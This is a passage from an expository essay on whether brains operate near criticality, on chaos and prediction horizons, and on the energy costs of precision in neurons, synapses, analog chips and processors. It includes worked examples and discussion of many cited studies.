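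The number of avalanches involving n electrodes was proportional to n<sup>−1.5</sup>, as theory predicts for a critical branching process. For every 10,000 avalanches at a single electrode, that formula gives about 21 involving all 60. When Beggs and Plenz weakened inhibition with the drug picrotoxin, the power law disappeared. Activity then either stayed very small or swept across the whole slice, as it does in epileptic tissue. The power law returned after they washed the drug out.

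They also estimated m directly by counting how many electrodes were active in the bin after an avalanche began. The estimate was 1.04 for avalanches that started at one electrode and 0.90 for those that started at several, both with a standard deviation of 0.19. These figures are close to 1, but they don't distinguish a critical network from one with m = 0.90, whose average cascade has only ten spikes.

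In 2009, Woodrow Shew and colleagues tested whether criticality is useful to a network. They gave cultures of rat cortex electric pulses of different strengths and measured their dynamic range, the range of strengths a network can tell apart. If the response climbs from 10% to 90% of its full span as the stimulus rises from 1 unit to 100, the dynamic range is 20 decibels. Shew's team used drugs to weaken either excitation or inhibition, and the dynamic range was greatest in between, where the avalanches looked critical.

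The branching model explains why dynamic range is greatest near the critical point. Weak stimuli die out in a network far below that point, while far above it even a weak stimulus activates nearly the whole network, so a stronger one makes little difference. Because the experimenters changed the state of the tissue themselves, their results are better evidence that being near the critical point is beneficial than a correlation would be. But dynamic range is only one ability, and the cultures had no task to perform.

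Researchers have since reported avalanches in living animals, including zebrafish, turtles, rodents, monkeys and humans (Morrell et al., 2023). *Criticality at work* (2024) reports that mice did better on a visual task when activity in their visual cortex showed stronger signs of criticality.

Hengen and Shew's review, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, analyses 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024. They attribute much of the long disagreement about critical brains to the width of the time bins researchers use in their analysis. The strongest negative results came from studies with bins of around a millisecond, which can split one avalanche into several small ones when the recording is sparse. Beggs and Plenz had already found that the exponent changed with the bin width and equalled −1.5 only when the bins matched the average interval between signals.

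Short time bins can hide criticality, and the choice of bins can also distort the evidence for it. *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (Erdi and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues of a simulated network whose dynamics never changed. When the researchers changed only the time bins and other steps in the measurement, the exponents shifted substantially.

In *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition* (Middlebrooks, 2025), an interview with both scientists, Hengen describes two experiments that link criticality to learning. In the first, young ferrets spent hours watching bars tilted at one angle, which makes neurons in the visual cortex favour that angle. The closer an animal's cortex was to criticality beforehand, the more its neurons changed, and in a linear fit this closeness accounted for 99% of the variation between animals. This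 result is a correlation. In the second experiment, Hengen's laboratory altered the sleep of mice to strengthen their near-critical activity, and the mice learned complex tasks, such as hunting cockroaches, in about a fifth of the usual time. However, the altered sleep might have helped the mice in some other way.

### Power laws without criticality

Many of these studies infer criticality from power laws, which can also have other causes. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), Hengen acknowledged that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise". His team used a stricter test, the exponent relation.

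This test uses three exponents. Suppose the frequency of avalanches of size s falls like s<sup>−τ</sup>, the frequency of avalanches of duration t falls like t<sup>−α</sup>, and the average size of avalanches of duration t grows like t<sup>γ</sup>. At a critical point, the three should satisfy

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\tau - 1}.$$

A critical branching process has τ = 1.5 and α = 2, so γ should be 2. An avalanche that lasts twice as long should then be four times as large on average.

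Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed in 2017 that simulated networks can produce power laws away from any critical point. The power laws remained even when they replaced the interacting neurons with units that fired at random without influencing one another. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?* (2021), they applied the full set of tests from a prominent study to two systems that they knew were not critical, and both systems passed every test.

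A shared influence can produce this result. Morrell's team simulated neurons that respond to a common, slowly changing signal. When the signal is high, many neurons fire and keep firing, which resembles a long cascade even though no neuron has triggered another. Similarly, thousands of people may switch on their kettles at half-time in a football match without prompting one another.

Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, found that power laws fit avalanche sizes significantly better than exponential, lognormal or gamma distributions do. This is good evidence about the shape of the distribution, but a shared signal could produce the same shape without the network being near a critical point. Experiments that push a network away from its normal state, such as those with picrotoxin, are more informative about the cause.

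### How close cortex comes to the critical point

Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann estimated m from recordings of rats, cats and monkeys without relying on power laws. Their method works even when electrodes pick up only a tiny fraction of the neurons.

Their method measures how well the number of spikes in one time step predicts the number k steps later. In a branching process, the slope of that relationship is bm<sup>k</sup>, where b depends on how many neurons the electrodes record. The first three slopes might be 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 when the electrodes record every neuron, and 0.049, 0.048 and 0.047 when they record only a few. The second set is much smaller, but in both sets each slope is about 98% of the one before, so m is 0.98.

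Wilting and Priesemann typically estimated m for cortex at around 0.98 with four-millisecond steps, slightly below the critical point. At that value, an extra burst of activity takes about 140 milliseconds to fall by half, compared with 26 milliseconds at m = 0.90. The network keeps a trace of recent events for a useful length of time, and its cascades still have a finite average size.

The review *25 years of criticality in neuroscience* (2019) suggests that brains might stay below the critical point because good performance probably requires balancing competing properties, such as detecting faint stimuli and telling different stimuli apart. The best balance may lie away from criticality. Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point* (2018) reports that other physicists also think brains perform best near the critical point but not exactly at it.

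Shew doesn't think this is a serious objection. He told Middlebrooks that the benefits of criticality fade gradually as a network moves away from it, so asking whether a brain is exactly critical is misguided. Hengen compared the critical point to normal body temperature, which doctors treat as a target even though nobody's temperature is always exactly right. On this view, m = 0.98 supports the hypothesis. But the difference between 0.98 and 1 matters a lot for prediction, because the average cascade is 50 spikes at m = 0.98 and infinite at m = 1.

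There may be no single value of m for the whole cortex. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (*Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, 2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. The subnetworks linked to arousal were closest to it and had the best dynamic range. Stefens and colleagues warn that recordings from a small area miss overlapping avalanches and make cortex look further below criticality than it is. Wilting and Priesemann's method corrects for unrecorded neurons but treats the activity as one process, so some subnetworks could be closer to 1 even when the estimate is 0.98.

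In other recordings, brain activity was further from the supposed critical point. Nautilus describes an analysis of public data from mice whose neurons spent most of their time firing out of step with one another. Mauro Copelli, one of the researchers, suggested that the mice might have slept badly during the experiment.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Researchers also study a related boundary, between order and chaos. Two runs of a system that start almost alike become more alike if the system is ordered and move apart if it is chaotic. While the difference between them is small, it changes exponentially, from ε at the start to roughly εe<sup>λt</sup> after t steps. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is negative for an ordered system, positive for a chaotic one and zero at the boundary.

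If a forecaster can tolerate an error of δ, the forecast stays useful until the prediction horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

If λ = 0.5 per step and δ = 0.1, an initial error of 10<sup>−6</sup> gives a horizon of about 23 steps. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely, to within 10<sup>−12</sup>, extends the horizon only to about 51 steps, because each tenfold gain in precision adds fewer than five.

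The horizon limits exact prediction only for someone who measures the system imperfectly. For someone who has a deterministic program and the exact numbers stored in its memory, ε is zero, and rerunning the program reproduces every step, however chaotic it is.

Chaos does not prevent the other kinds of prediction either. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). This rule is chaotic. Small errors double at each step on average, so an initial error of one millionth exceeds 0.1 after about 17 steps. Yet for almost every starting number, half of the values in the long run are below ½. It is also easy to prove that x stays between 0 and 1, because 4x(1 − x) is never negative in that range and reaches its maximum of 1 at x = ½.

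Ganguly bases his suggested tradeoff between capacity and long-term predictability on this horizon, but he offers no data to support the tradeoff and no way to measure capacity. The horizon formula contains λ, δ and ε, but no term for how well a system performs.

Ganguly also argues that no agent can compute its own prediction horizon for every possible chaotic environment, because that would require solving the halting problem. Like Lloyd's theorem about general predictors, the argument is about a single method that must work in all cases. A forecaster can still estimate the horizon for a particular system, as meteorologists do for the weather.

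If computation is best at the edge of chaos, Ganguly's tradeoff applies only on the ordered side, where moving towards the edge would improve computation but make the system more sensitive. In a deeply chaotic system, moving towards the edge would improve computation and also make the system easier to predict. In the example above, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.05 extends the prediction horizon from 23 steps to 230.

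### Networks at the edge of chaos

The idea that computation is best at this edge owes much to Christopher Langton's work on cellular automata. In 1990, he described automata by the share of their rule entries that produce an active cell. As he raised this share from zero, the typical automaton went from order to chaos. In between, he found long-lived, complicated patterns, and one cell's state gave the most information about the states of others.

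This share describes how rules typically behave, but it is a poor guide to any particular rule. Rule 30, whose pattern looks random, and rule 204, under which every cell keeps its colour forever, both produce black for four of the eight colourings.

Norman Packard reported in 1988 that automata evolve towards the edge of chaos when they have to perform a task. The task was to turn a whole row one colour if it started with more black cells than white, and the other colour if it started with more white. Packard started with random rules, kept the best, recombined and altered them, and repeated the process. In the surviving rules, about 23% or 83% of the entries were black, which is close to the transitions between order and chaos.

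Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield tried to replicate this in 1993, but their best rules clustered near 0.5 instead. They pointed out that the task treats black and white alike, so a rule that strongly favours one colour will make more mistakes. One of the best rules then known for the task had a share of exactly 0.5. They concluded that Packard's result probably came from details of his evolutionary procedure.

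Other evidence for the edge of chaos comes from artificial neural networks. In 2004, Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger studied random networks of on-off units that received a stream of input bits. They gave two copies of each network the same input after changing the state of one unit in one copy. The difference between the copies soon vanished in ordered networks and spread in chaotic ones. They then trained a simple output unit to compute properties of recent inputs, such as whether three successive bits contained an odd number of ones. The output unit performed best when the network was near the boundary between order and chaos.

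An ordered network performs badly on such a task because the effects of its inputs fade too quickly. A chaotic network also performs badly, because its state depends on tiny differences from long ago as well as on the inputs that matter.

Networks of this type, in which only the output is trained, are called reservoir computers. They do not always work best at the edge of instability. Thomas Carroll (2020) found two cases in which performance fell as a reservoir computer approached instability, one because the network's state stopped being a reliable function of its input, and the other because the network was poorly suited to the problem.

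Whether criticality helps also depends on the difficulty of the task. In 2020, Benjamin Cramer and colleagues built a network of 32 artificial neurons on a chip and moved it towards or away from criticality by changing the strength of its input. At criticality, abstract measures of the network's capacity peaked, and the network did better on complex tasks, which required it to combine many past inputs, but worse on simple ones.

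Hengen told Middlebrooks that he and his colleagues had repeated this finding with reservoir computers. The networks didn't need criticality for trivial tasks, and they failed at tasks far beyond their ability with or without it. They performed best at criticality when the task's difficulty matched their size. This gives the tradeoff some support, because people rarely want highly capable systems for trivial tasks.

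*Signatures of criticality in efficient coding networks* reports that a network optimised only for how well it encoded its input produced power-law avalanches that also satisfied the exponent relation. Efficient networks may therefore tend towards criticality, although Destexhe and Touboul's objection applies here too, since networks that are not critical can pass the same tests.

### From spikes to behaviour

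Even if cortex operates at m = 0.98, where one extra spike leads to 49 more on average, the animal's behaviour isn't necessarily hard to predict, because a movement depends on the combined activity of many neurons. If 10,000 independent cascades contribute to a muscle's force, the standard deviation of their total is only 7% of the mean, compared with 3% at m = 0.90.

Cascades that respond to a shared signal, such as arousal, rise and fall together, so averaging over more of them doesn't remove the shared variation. An observer can sometimes measure that signal and account for it. Prediction is harder when an animal is almost equally inclined towards two actions, because a small difference in activity may determine which one it takes.

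Practice also changes the dynamics. In the interview with Middlebrooks, Hengen gave the example of a rat that has pressed a lever 25,000 times. During the press, activity in its motor cortex is rigid, repetitive and far from critical. When the rat walks away, the activity moves back towards criticality. Hengen thinks an animal needs criticality to find a new solution but not to repeat an old one. If he is right, a brain that is sensitive while learning a task can become predictable when performing it after practice.

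Hengen also compared a jumbo jet, which is very stable but slow to turn, with an F-16 fighter, which can turn quickly because it is close to being uncontrollable. The comparison illustrates the value of sensitivity, but the F-16 also shows that an unstable system can behave predictably. Its designers deliberately made the airframe slightly unstable and added computers that constantly adjust the control surfaces so that the aircraft responds reliably to the pilot.

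Brains also have feedback mechanisms. Erdi and Ribeiro describe simulations by Richner and colleagues in which a fixed balance of excitation and inhibition couldn't keep a network stable as its input changed. The network also needed mechanisms that respond to its activity, such as neurons that fire less readily after firing a lot.

Even with feedback, a system may need some distance from the critical point in case its conditions change. At m = 0.98, the network reaches criticality if the number of spikes that each spike triggers rises by just over 2%, and any further rise risks runaway activity. At m = 0.90, that number would have to rise by 11% to reach criticality. The larger margin reduces the average response to a single spike from 50 spikes to 10, which may hurt performance only slightly on simple tasks but considerably on tasks that depend on faint signals or long memory.

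## Noise, energy and reliability in neurons and hardware

A brain near a critical point amplifies small random events, and its own parts produce many of them. Most spikes that reach a synapse, the junction between two neurons, fail to transmit a signal. One explanation is that reliable parts would use too much energy. If that is right, saving energy unavoidably makes brains less predictable, and it may do the same to any machine that has to run on as little power as a brain, about 20 watts.

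### The least energy that precision can cost

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed for a given level of precision. A molecular motor, for example, is a protein that uses chemical fuel to move along a track inside a cell. Heat jostles it, so although most of its steps are forwards, some are backwards. Barato and Seifert (2015), in *Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation for Biomolecular Processes*, asked how much energy such a motor must use before anyone can predict how far it has gone.

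Suppose the motor steps forwards at rate f and backwards at rate b. After time t it has moved (f − b)t steps on average, with variance (f + b)t. The squared relative error, ε², is the variance divided by the square of the mean. Each net step uses up energy A, and thermodynamics requires that f/b = e<sup>A/kT</sup>. Here kT is the typical energy of thermal jostling, about 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. Multiplying the total energy by the squared relative error gives

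$$A(f-b)t \times \frac{f+b}{(f-b)^2\,t} = A\,\frac{f+b}{f-b} \ge 2kT.$$

This is the thermodynamic uncertainty relation. The time cancels out, so running the motor for longer doesn't by itself reduce the minimum energy needed for a given precision. For a relative error of 1%, ε² is 0.0001 and the motor must use at least 20,000 kT. For an error of 0.1%, the minimum is a hundred times as large.

Going slowly helps a motor get close to the minimum. The table compares three motors with the same forward rate and 1% precision. The first uses about as much energy per step as a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel.

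| Energy per net step | Energy for 1% precision | Net steps needed | Time, relative to the first motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kT | 200,000 kT | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 kT | 21,600 kT | 21,600 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 kT | 20,020 kT | 200,200 | 210 |

Barato and Seifert proved the relation for motors with a single cycle and for any system close to equilibrium, and conjectured that it holds more generally. According to *Stochastic thermodynamics* (2017), it holds for every thermodynamically consistent Markov process, meaning one whose next change depends only on its present state and whose rates obey the rule above. It applies to net counts in a steady state, such as steps taken, molecules made or charge moved. It doesn't apply to the share of time a molecule spends in one state, or to a machine driven by an outside clock, as most digital chips are.

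Neurons use far more energy than this limit requires. *Thermodynamic cost for precision of general counting observables* (2023) puts the minimum for the observed regularity of spikes at around 10<sup>−20</sup> joules per spike, but producing a spike takes about 10<sup>−11</sup> joules, a billion times as much. Chips also use far more than the minimum. Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. That is about 170 million kT per operation, more than 8,000 times the minimum for 1% precision, though the comparison is loose because the chip has a clock.

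Using more energy doesn't always make a system more regular. Zheng (2024), in *Trade-off between coherence and dissipation for excitable phase oscillators*, shows that both the dynamics and the energy budget limit precision in systems that, like neurons, can rest until noise sets them off.

The proven tradeoff between energy and exact prediction is far too weak to explain the noise in real brains and chips. Any stronger tradeoff has to come from how much energy particular components use.

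### Synapses that usually fail

When a spike arrives at a synapse, the sending neuron may release a small packet of neurotransmitter, a chemical that acts on the receiving neuron. More often than not, it releases nothing. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, point out that this looks wasteful, because the neuron has already used energy to produce the spike.

In 2002 William Levy and Robert Baxter argued that synaptic failures save energy. A neuron turns thousands of inputs into a single output, spike or no spike, so it can't pass on most of the information it receives, and sending it less information loses little. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* credits Levy, Baxter and Goldman with showing that a low chance of release can raise efficiency by conserving packets of neurotransmitter.

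Suppose 1,000 synapses receive a spike at the same moment, and each independently releases a packet with a probability of one in four. Nobody can predict which synapses will release one, but the total is fairly predictable. It averages 250, with a standard deviation of about 14, or around 5%. This variation will rarely change the receiving neuron's response unless the total is close to its threshold. The synapses use a quarter as many packets as they would if every one released a packet.

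Experimental evidence supports the idea that synapses maximise information per unit of energy. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier measurements at the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus. Larger currents than normal would carry more information, but either larger or smaller currents would carry less information per unit of energy.

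The rest of the evidence comes mostly from models. In simulations with Levy and Baxter's model neuron, Paprocki, Szczepanski and Kolbuk (2013), in *Information transmission efficiency in neuronal communication systems*, found that synaptic noise could as much as double transmission efficiency, especially in neurons with low thresholds. Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021), in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, modelled whole networks performing a task. Unreliable synapses still saved energy, and the networks spent most of their energy on a few important synapses. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* describes a similar model in which more reliable synapses used more energy. After training, the pattern of reliable and unreliable synapses resembled the one experimenters find in real tissue.

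Rusakov and colleagues caution that noise increases the total information a synapse transmits only under restricted conditions. More broadly, it improves the information transmitted per release. This is good evidence that saving energy makes single synapses unpredictable. Whether it also makes a neuron unpredictable depends on what happens to the signal after the synapse.

### Where the variability comes from

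Neurons in the cortex often respond differently to the same stimulus. One possible cause is that the mechanism for producing spikes is itself noisy. *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (Mainen and Sejnowski, 1995) tested this in slices of rat cortex by blocking the synapses with drugs and injecting the same current into single neurons up to 25 times.

Mainen and Sejnowski applied a steady current to neurons for 0.9 seconds on repeated trials. The first spike came at nearly the same time on every trial, with a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds. But small differences in the intervals between spikes added up, and the last spike varied by 31 milliseconds. They then added rapid fluctuations that resembled natural input. The same neurons, which would have seemed noisy from the first experiment alone, produced nearly all their spikes within a millisecond of the same times on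 every trial.

Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) found evidence that the spiking mechanism isn't noisy in living animals either. The remaining possible sources of variability are the synapses, which Mainen and Sejnowski had deliberately excluded, and the network.

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the part of living rats' cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike produces about 28 more in the neurons that receive it. These extra spikes soon change the exact pattern of firing, though activity need not grow 28-fold at every step, because some of them occur in inhibitory neurons, which suppress others. They calculated that such disturbances make a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, when a resting neuron is only about 20 millivolts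 below its firing threshold. They concluded that the cortex probably relies on how often neurons fire rather than exactly when.

The same region of cortex also provides good evidence on the other side. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from mice touching things with their whiskers. More than 70% of spikes came within brief windows just after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little as is mathematically possible.

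A detailed simulation suggests how both could be true. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) modeled a small piece of rat cortex with realistic noise. Random neurotransmitter release at synapses made two nearly identical runs diverge quickly, but weak input from the thalamus could temporarily overcome this and produce reliable spike times. As in the slices, the neurons fired predictably only while outside input was driving them.

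### Irregular neurons with an accurate output

Christian Machens and Sophie Denève have a different explanation for irregular firing, in which much of it isn't noise. In the version worked out in *Predictive Coding of Dynamical Variables in Balanced Spiking Networks* (Boerlin, Machens and Denève, 2013), a group of neurons represents a signal together, and a neuron fires only if its spike improves the group's estimate.

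In a simple example, two identical neurons represent a constant signal of 1. Other neurons estimate the signal by adding up their spikes. Each spike from either neuron raises the estimate by 0.2, and between spikes the estimate decays with a time constant of 50 milliseconds.

- A spike reduces the squared error only if the estimate is below 0.9. At exactly 0.9, a spike would take it to 1.1, which is just as wrong.
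- When the estimate falls to 0.9, both neurons are therefore about to fire. A tiny amount of noise decides which one goes first.
- The spike raises the estimate to 1.1 and inhibits the other neuron, which no longer has an error to correct.
- The estimate takes 50 × ln(1.1/0.9), or about 10 milliseconds, to fall to 0.9 again.

Together the two neurons produce one spike every 10 milliseconds, and the estimate is never more than 10% off. Each neuron on its own looks random, as if a coin toss decided every 10 milliseconds whether it fired. Half of its intervals last 10 milliseconds, a quarter last 20 and an eighth last 30. Someone recording from only one neuron would think it very noisy, but could predict the output almost perfectly by recording from both.

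The coordination also saves a lot of energy. If the two neurons fired at random at the same average rate, without inhibiting each other, the estimate would typically be off by 32% instead of 6%. Getting the error down to 6% would then take about 30 times as many spikes, each with a smaller effect.

But efficiency doesn't *require* the coin tosses. The two neurons could take turns and give an equally good estimate with the same number of spikes. The efficient arrangement makes it unimportant which neuron fires. In a network of thousands of neurons, a huge number of spike patterns represent the same signal equally well, and small disturbances can push the network from one pattern to another without affecting the output. Denève (2013), in *Rescuing the spike*, says that neurons in such a network start out firing regularly and in step. As they learn to represent the signal efficiently, they fire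 less often and much more irregularly. Brendel, Bourdoukan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to represent signals spike by spike*, also describe single neurons whose firing varies while the population's code stays precise.

In the example, an extra spike when the estimate is at 1.0 pushes it to 1.2. The estimate is back within 10% of the signal in less than five milliseconds, but every later spike comes at a different time. Large changes in the spikes, such as those that followed London's extra spike, therefore don't show whether the brain's computation has changed. London and colleagues regard the voltage fluctuations they inferred as pure noise. Recordings of many neurons at once could help to settle the question by showing whether the others compensate when one fires unexpectedly.

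The theory only partly fits real neurons. *Computational Account of Spontaneous Activity as a Signature of Predictive Coding* (Koren and Denève, 2017) found that with realistic noise and delays, very tight coordination can take far too many spikes, so the best network is more loosely coordinated. *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* (Koren, Blanco Malerba and colleagues) used more realistic neurons, separated into excitatory and inhibitory types. The most efficient network matched several measured features of cortex, such as the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons, but it only tracked simple signals, which is a much simpler task than deciding what to do.

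### Rats that switch to random choices

Even if the brain can average out its noise, an animal sometimes does better by being unpredictable, as in matching pennies. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats play a similar game in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*. On each trial, a rat chose a left or right port while a computer program tried to predict its choice from its history. The rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so a rat choosing at random with equal odds would beat the program half the time.

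The rats won 42% of the time in their first session against a weak program, and a few eventually reached 60%. Random choices would not win that often, so these rats had learned something about the program and were exploiting it. The strongest program combined many weak patterns in a rat's behaviour into one good prediction. The rats won about 48% of the time against it, and their choices were close to random.

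Tervo and colleagues then changed the game without telling the rats, so that one sequence, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. Rats that had been playing a program of medium strength discovered this within three sessions, but those that had played the strongest program did no better than chance, apparently because they had stopped paying attention to which choices were rewarded.

The experimenters could also control the switch, which depended on the chemical noradrenaline. A small nucleus in the brainstem delivers it to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in using past experience to make choices. Suppressing this input let rats that had faced the strongest program learn the sequence about as well as the others, and boosting it stopped rats that had faced the middling program from learning.

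So a rat's brain can produce either patterned or nearly random behaviour with the same noisy, low-energy parts. The experiment does not prove that the random choices were truly random, as Tervo and colleagues acknowledge. But if one chemical signal can reduce the variability, it seems unlikely to be an unavoidable by-product of saving energy.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

Engineers have known since the 1950s that unreliable parts can make a reliable machine. In lectures in 1952, John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from components that each fail at random, say once in 200 operations.

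Running three copies and taking a majority vote hardly improves reliability if the component that counts the votes fails as often as each copy. If each fails once in 200 operations, two or more copies fail together only about once in 13,000, but the vote counter still fails once in 200. Von Neumann instead carried each signal on a bundle of wires throughout the computation and treated it as a 1 if nearly all of them carried a 1. After each step, he mixed the wires and took votes in small groups to correct those that disagreed with the rest.

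This works, but he estimated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Later theorists found more efficient constructions. If the failure rate is low enough, a circuit of n perfect gates can be replaced by a circuit of noisy gates whose size grows like n log n, and for some functions no construction can grow more slowly. At that rate, going from a million perfect gates to a billion increases the number of noisy gates needed per perfect gate by only 50%.

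Modern digital chips mostly avoid this overhead by using parts that almost never fail, and making a part reliable takes less energy than the thermodynamic uncertainty relation might suggest. If an energy barrier E separates a bit's two states, heat flips the bit at a rate roughly proportional to e<sup>−E/kT</sup>. Doubling the barrier from 30 kT to 60 kT makes such flips about ten trillion times rarer. By contrast, doubling the energy reduces the error in a count or a current by less than a third. Designers can therefore get repeatable behaviour by storing everything as bits, and even 60 kT is a tiny fraction of the energy a chip uses for one operation.

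### Imprecise, analog and probabilistic chips

The climate physicist Tim Palmer has argued that weather models use more precision than they need, because they only roughly estimate clouds and turbulence, and calculating those estimates to fifteen decimal places is wasteful. He proposed computing less exactly and using the freed computing power for finer detail. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts took a step in this direction in 2021, when it halved the number of bits in most of its forecast calculations and used the freed computing power to add more layers of atmosphere to its ensemble forecasts.

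Rounding to fewer digits reduces precision, but two runs with the same program and inputs can still agree to the last bit. Palmer has also discussed a more radical way to save energy, which is to run chips at such low voltages that they sometimes make mistakes. Unlike rounding, this makes the machine harder to predict. Cutting the voltage by 30% roughly halves the energy per switch.

Analog chips save energy in another way. A digital chip needs on the order of n² single-bit operations to multiply two n-bit numbers. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton explains that an analog chip can represent one number as a voltage and the other as a conductance (how easily a component lets current through). The charge that flows in a fixed time is proportional to their product, and charges from many components add up automatically.

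The thermodynamic uncertainty relation covers this process. A plain resistor with only thermal noise exactly meets the 2kT limit. Going from 8 bits of precision to 16 makes the permitted error 256 times smaller, so the analog minimum energy rises 65,536-fold, while a digital multiplication takes only about four times as many bit operations. Analog hardware is therefore most likely to compete with digital hardware on tasks that tolerate rough arithmetic, as neural networks often do.

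Results from 2025 suggest how much energy analog and probabilistic hardware could save. Microsoft researchers reported in *Nature* that they had built a small analog computer that calculates with light, and estimated that a larger one could be over a hundred times as energy-efficient as leading AI processors. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere retrained small language models to tolerate the noise of analog chips, and in simulations the models did about as well as digital ones with 4-bit weights. The start-up Extropic is developing probabilistic chips, whose circuits flip at random between 0 and 1 with adjustable probabilities. It calculated that such a chip could match a standard processor on a simple image-generation test with about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The Microsoft and Extropic energy savings are projections by the hardware's developers, who have a reason to be optimistic.

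On hardware like this, two runs on the same input may differ. An auditor can't reproduce them from a recorded seed, because the randomness comes from heat or electrical noise. The operator could record every random bit, but storing them would use some of the energy the hardware saves. Statistical prediction is unaffected. In IBM's result, for example, the noise alters individual outputs, but the model's average score is stable.

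### Machines that nobody can copy exactly

Hinton takes the argument for analog hardware further. Computer science depends on separating software from hardware, so that the same program or set of weights can run on any number of machines and outlast any one of them. Hinton argues that giving this up could save a huge amount of energy and make chips far cheaper to produce. Manufacturers could let every chip come out slightly different, with unknown quirks in its connections, and each chip would learn to do its task with those quirks. Its weights would be useless on any other chip, so what it had learned would be lost when the chip failed. He calls this "mortal computation" and thinks it may be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts.

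The quirks are different from noise. A chip with fixed quirks might respond to the same input in the same way every time, and in principle someone could measure the quirks and simulate them. Copying would then be possible but laborious, and it might use more energy than the chip ever saved. Nobody has yet shown that mortal computation works for large networks. Hinton's experiments used small ones, and he says it is not yet known how well his learning method scales.

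If it did work, developers could no longer test one copy of a model and apply the results to millions of identical copies, as they can today. The 300 failure-free tests that support a failure rate below 1% would cover only one mortal machine. A fleet of 10,000 would need three million tests, and more whenever the machines learned something new.

Instead of copying, Hinton proposes distillation, which trains a new chip to match an old chip's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. The old chip's test results only partly apply to the new one. Suppose the old chip fails on one input in 10,000 and the new one agrees with it on 99.9% of inputs. The new chip might be wrong every time they disagree, so we can conclude only that it fails on at most 11 inputs in 10,000. When the old chip rarely fails, this limit depends mostly on how often the two chips disagree.

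Investigating an accident would be harder too. After a digital system fails, engineers can load the same weights onto another machine and replay the inputs as often as they like. With a mortal machine, they would need the unit that failed, which the accident might have damaged or destroyed.

Some guarantees don't require a copy of the chip. If an ordinary digital circuit caps an infusion pump's dose at 100, the proof that the dose never exceeds that limit still holds when a chip that nobody can duplicate computes the requested dose.

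## What predictability costs in processors, software and model serving

A circuit that caps an infusion pump's dose also has to act in time. Engineers who build such controllers need to know the worst-case execution time, which is the longest a program can take on a given processor for any input and any starting state of the hardware. They can rarely find it exactly, so they prove an upper bound that holds for every run but doesn't predict how long a particular run will take. Reineke, Grund and colleagues (2007) point out in *Timing predictability of cache replacement policies* that the bound must be tight to be useful. For example, a proof that an airbag will inflate within ten seconds doesn't show that it will inflate in time to protect anyone.

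### Processors

Much of a modern processor's speed depends on programs continuing to behave as they did recently. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A branch predictor guesses which way a program will go at its next decision, so that the processor can start work on the likely path early. Out-of-order execution lets later instructions run while earlier ones wait for data. These features raise average speed, but they make the time an instruction takes depend on what ran before it.

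Suppose a program reads memory 1,000 times. A read takes 1 clock cycle if the data are in the cache (a hit) and 100 cycles if they aren't (a miss). If 980 reads are hits, the reads take 2,980 cycles. If an analyst can prove only 700 hits, they must allow for 300 misses, or 30,700 cycles, about ten times the true figure. Without the cache, the reads would always take 100,000 cycles. So the cache lowers the provable bound, but it lowers the usual time much more. Engineers have to buy a processor fast enough for the bound, and most of its capacity goes unused.

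seL4 is a small operating-system kernel. Its developers calculated that it would always respond to an interrupt, an urgent signal from a device, within 481 microseconds. The longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds, about a fifth of that limit.

An analyst who can't tell whether a read is a hit would like to assume a miss and move on, but this isn't always safe. In a timing anomaly, a faster step makes the whole program slower. Suppose a processor has one multiplier and four instructions to run:

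- A reads a number from memory, which takes 1 cycle on a hit and 4 on a miss.
- B needs A's result and occupies the multiplier for 5 cycles.
- C is ready at cycle 2 and occupies the multiplier for 3 cycles.
- D needs C's result and takes 10 cycles elsewhere on the chip.

If A is a hit, B takes the multiplier at cycle 1, C waits until cycle 6, and D finishes at cycle 19. If A is a miss, C gets the multiplier first and D finishes at cycle 15. The analyst therefore has to follow both cases, and 20 uncertain reads can produce about a million combinations.

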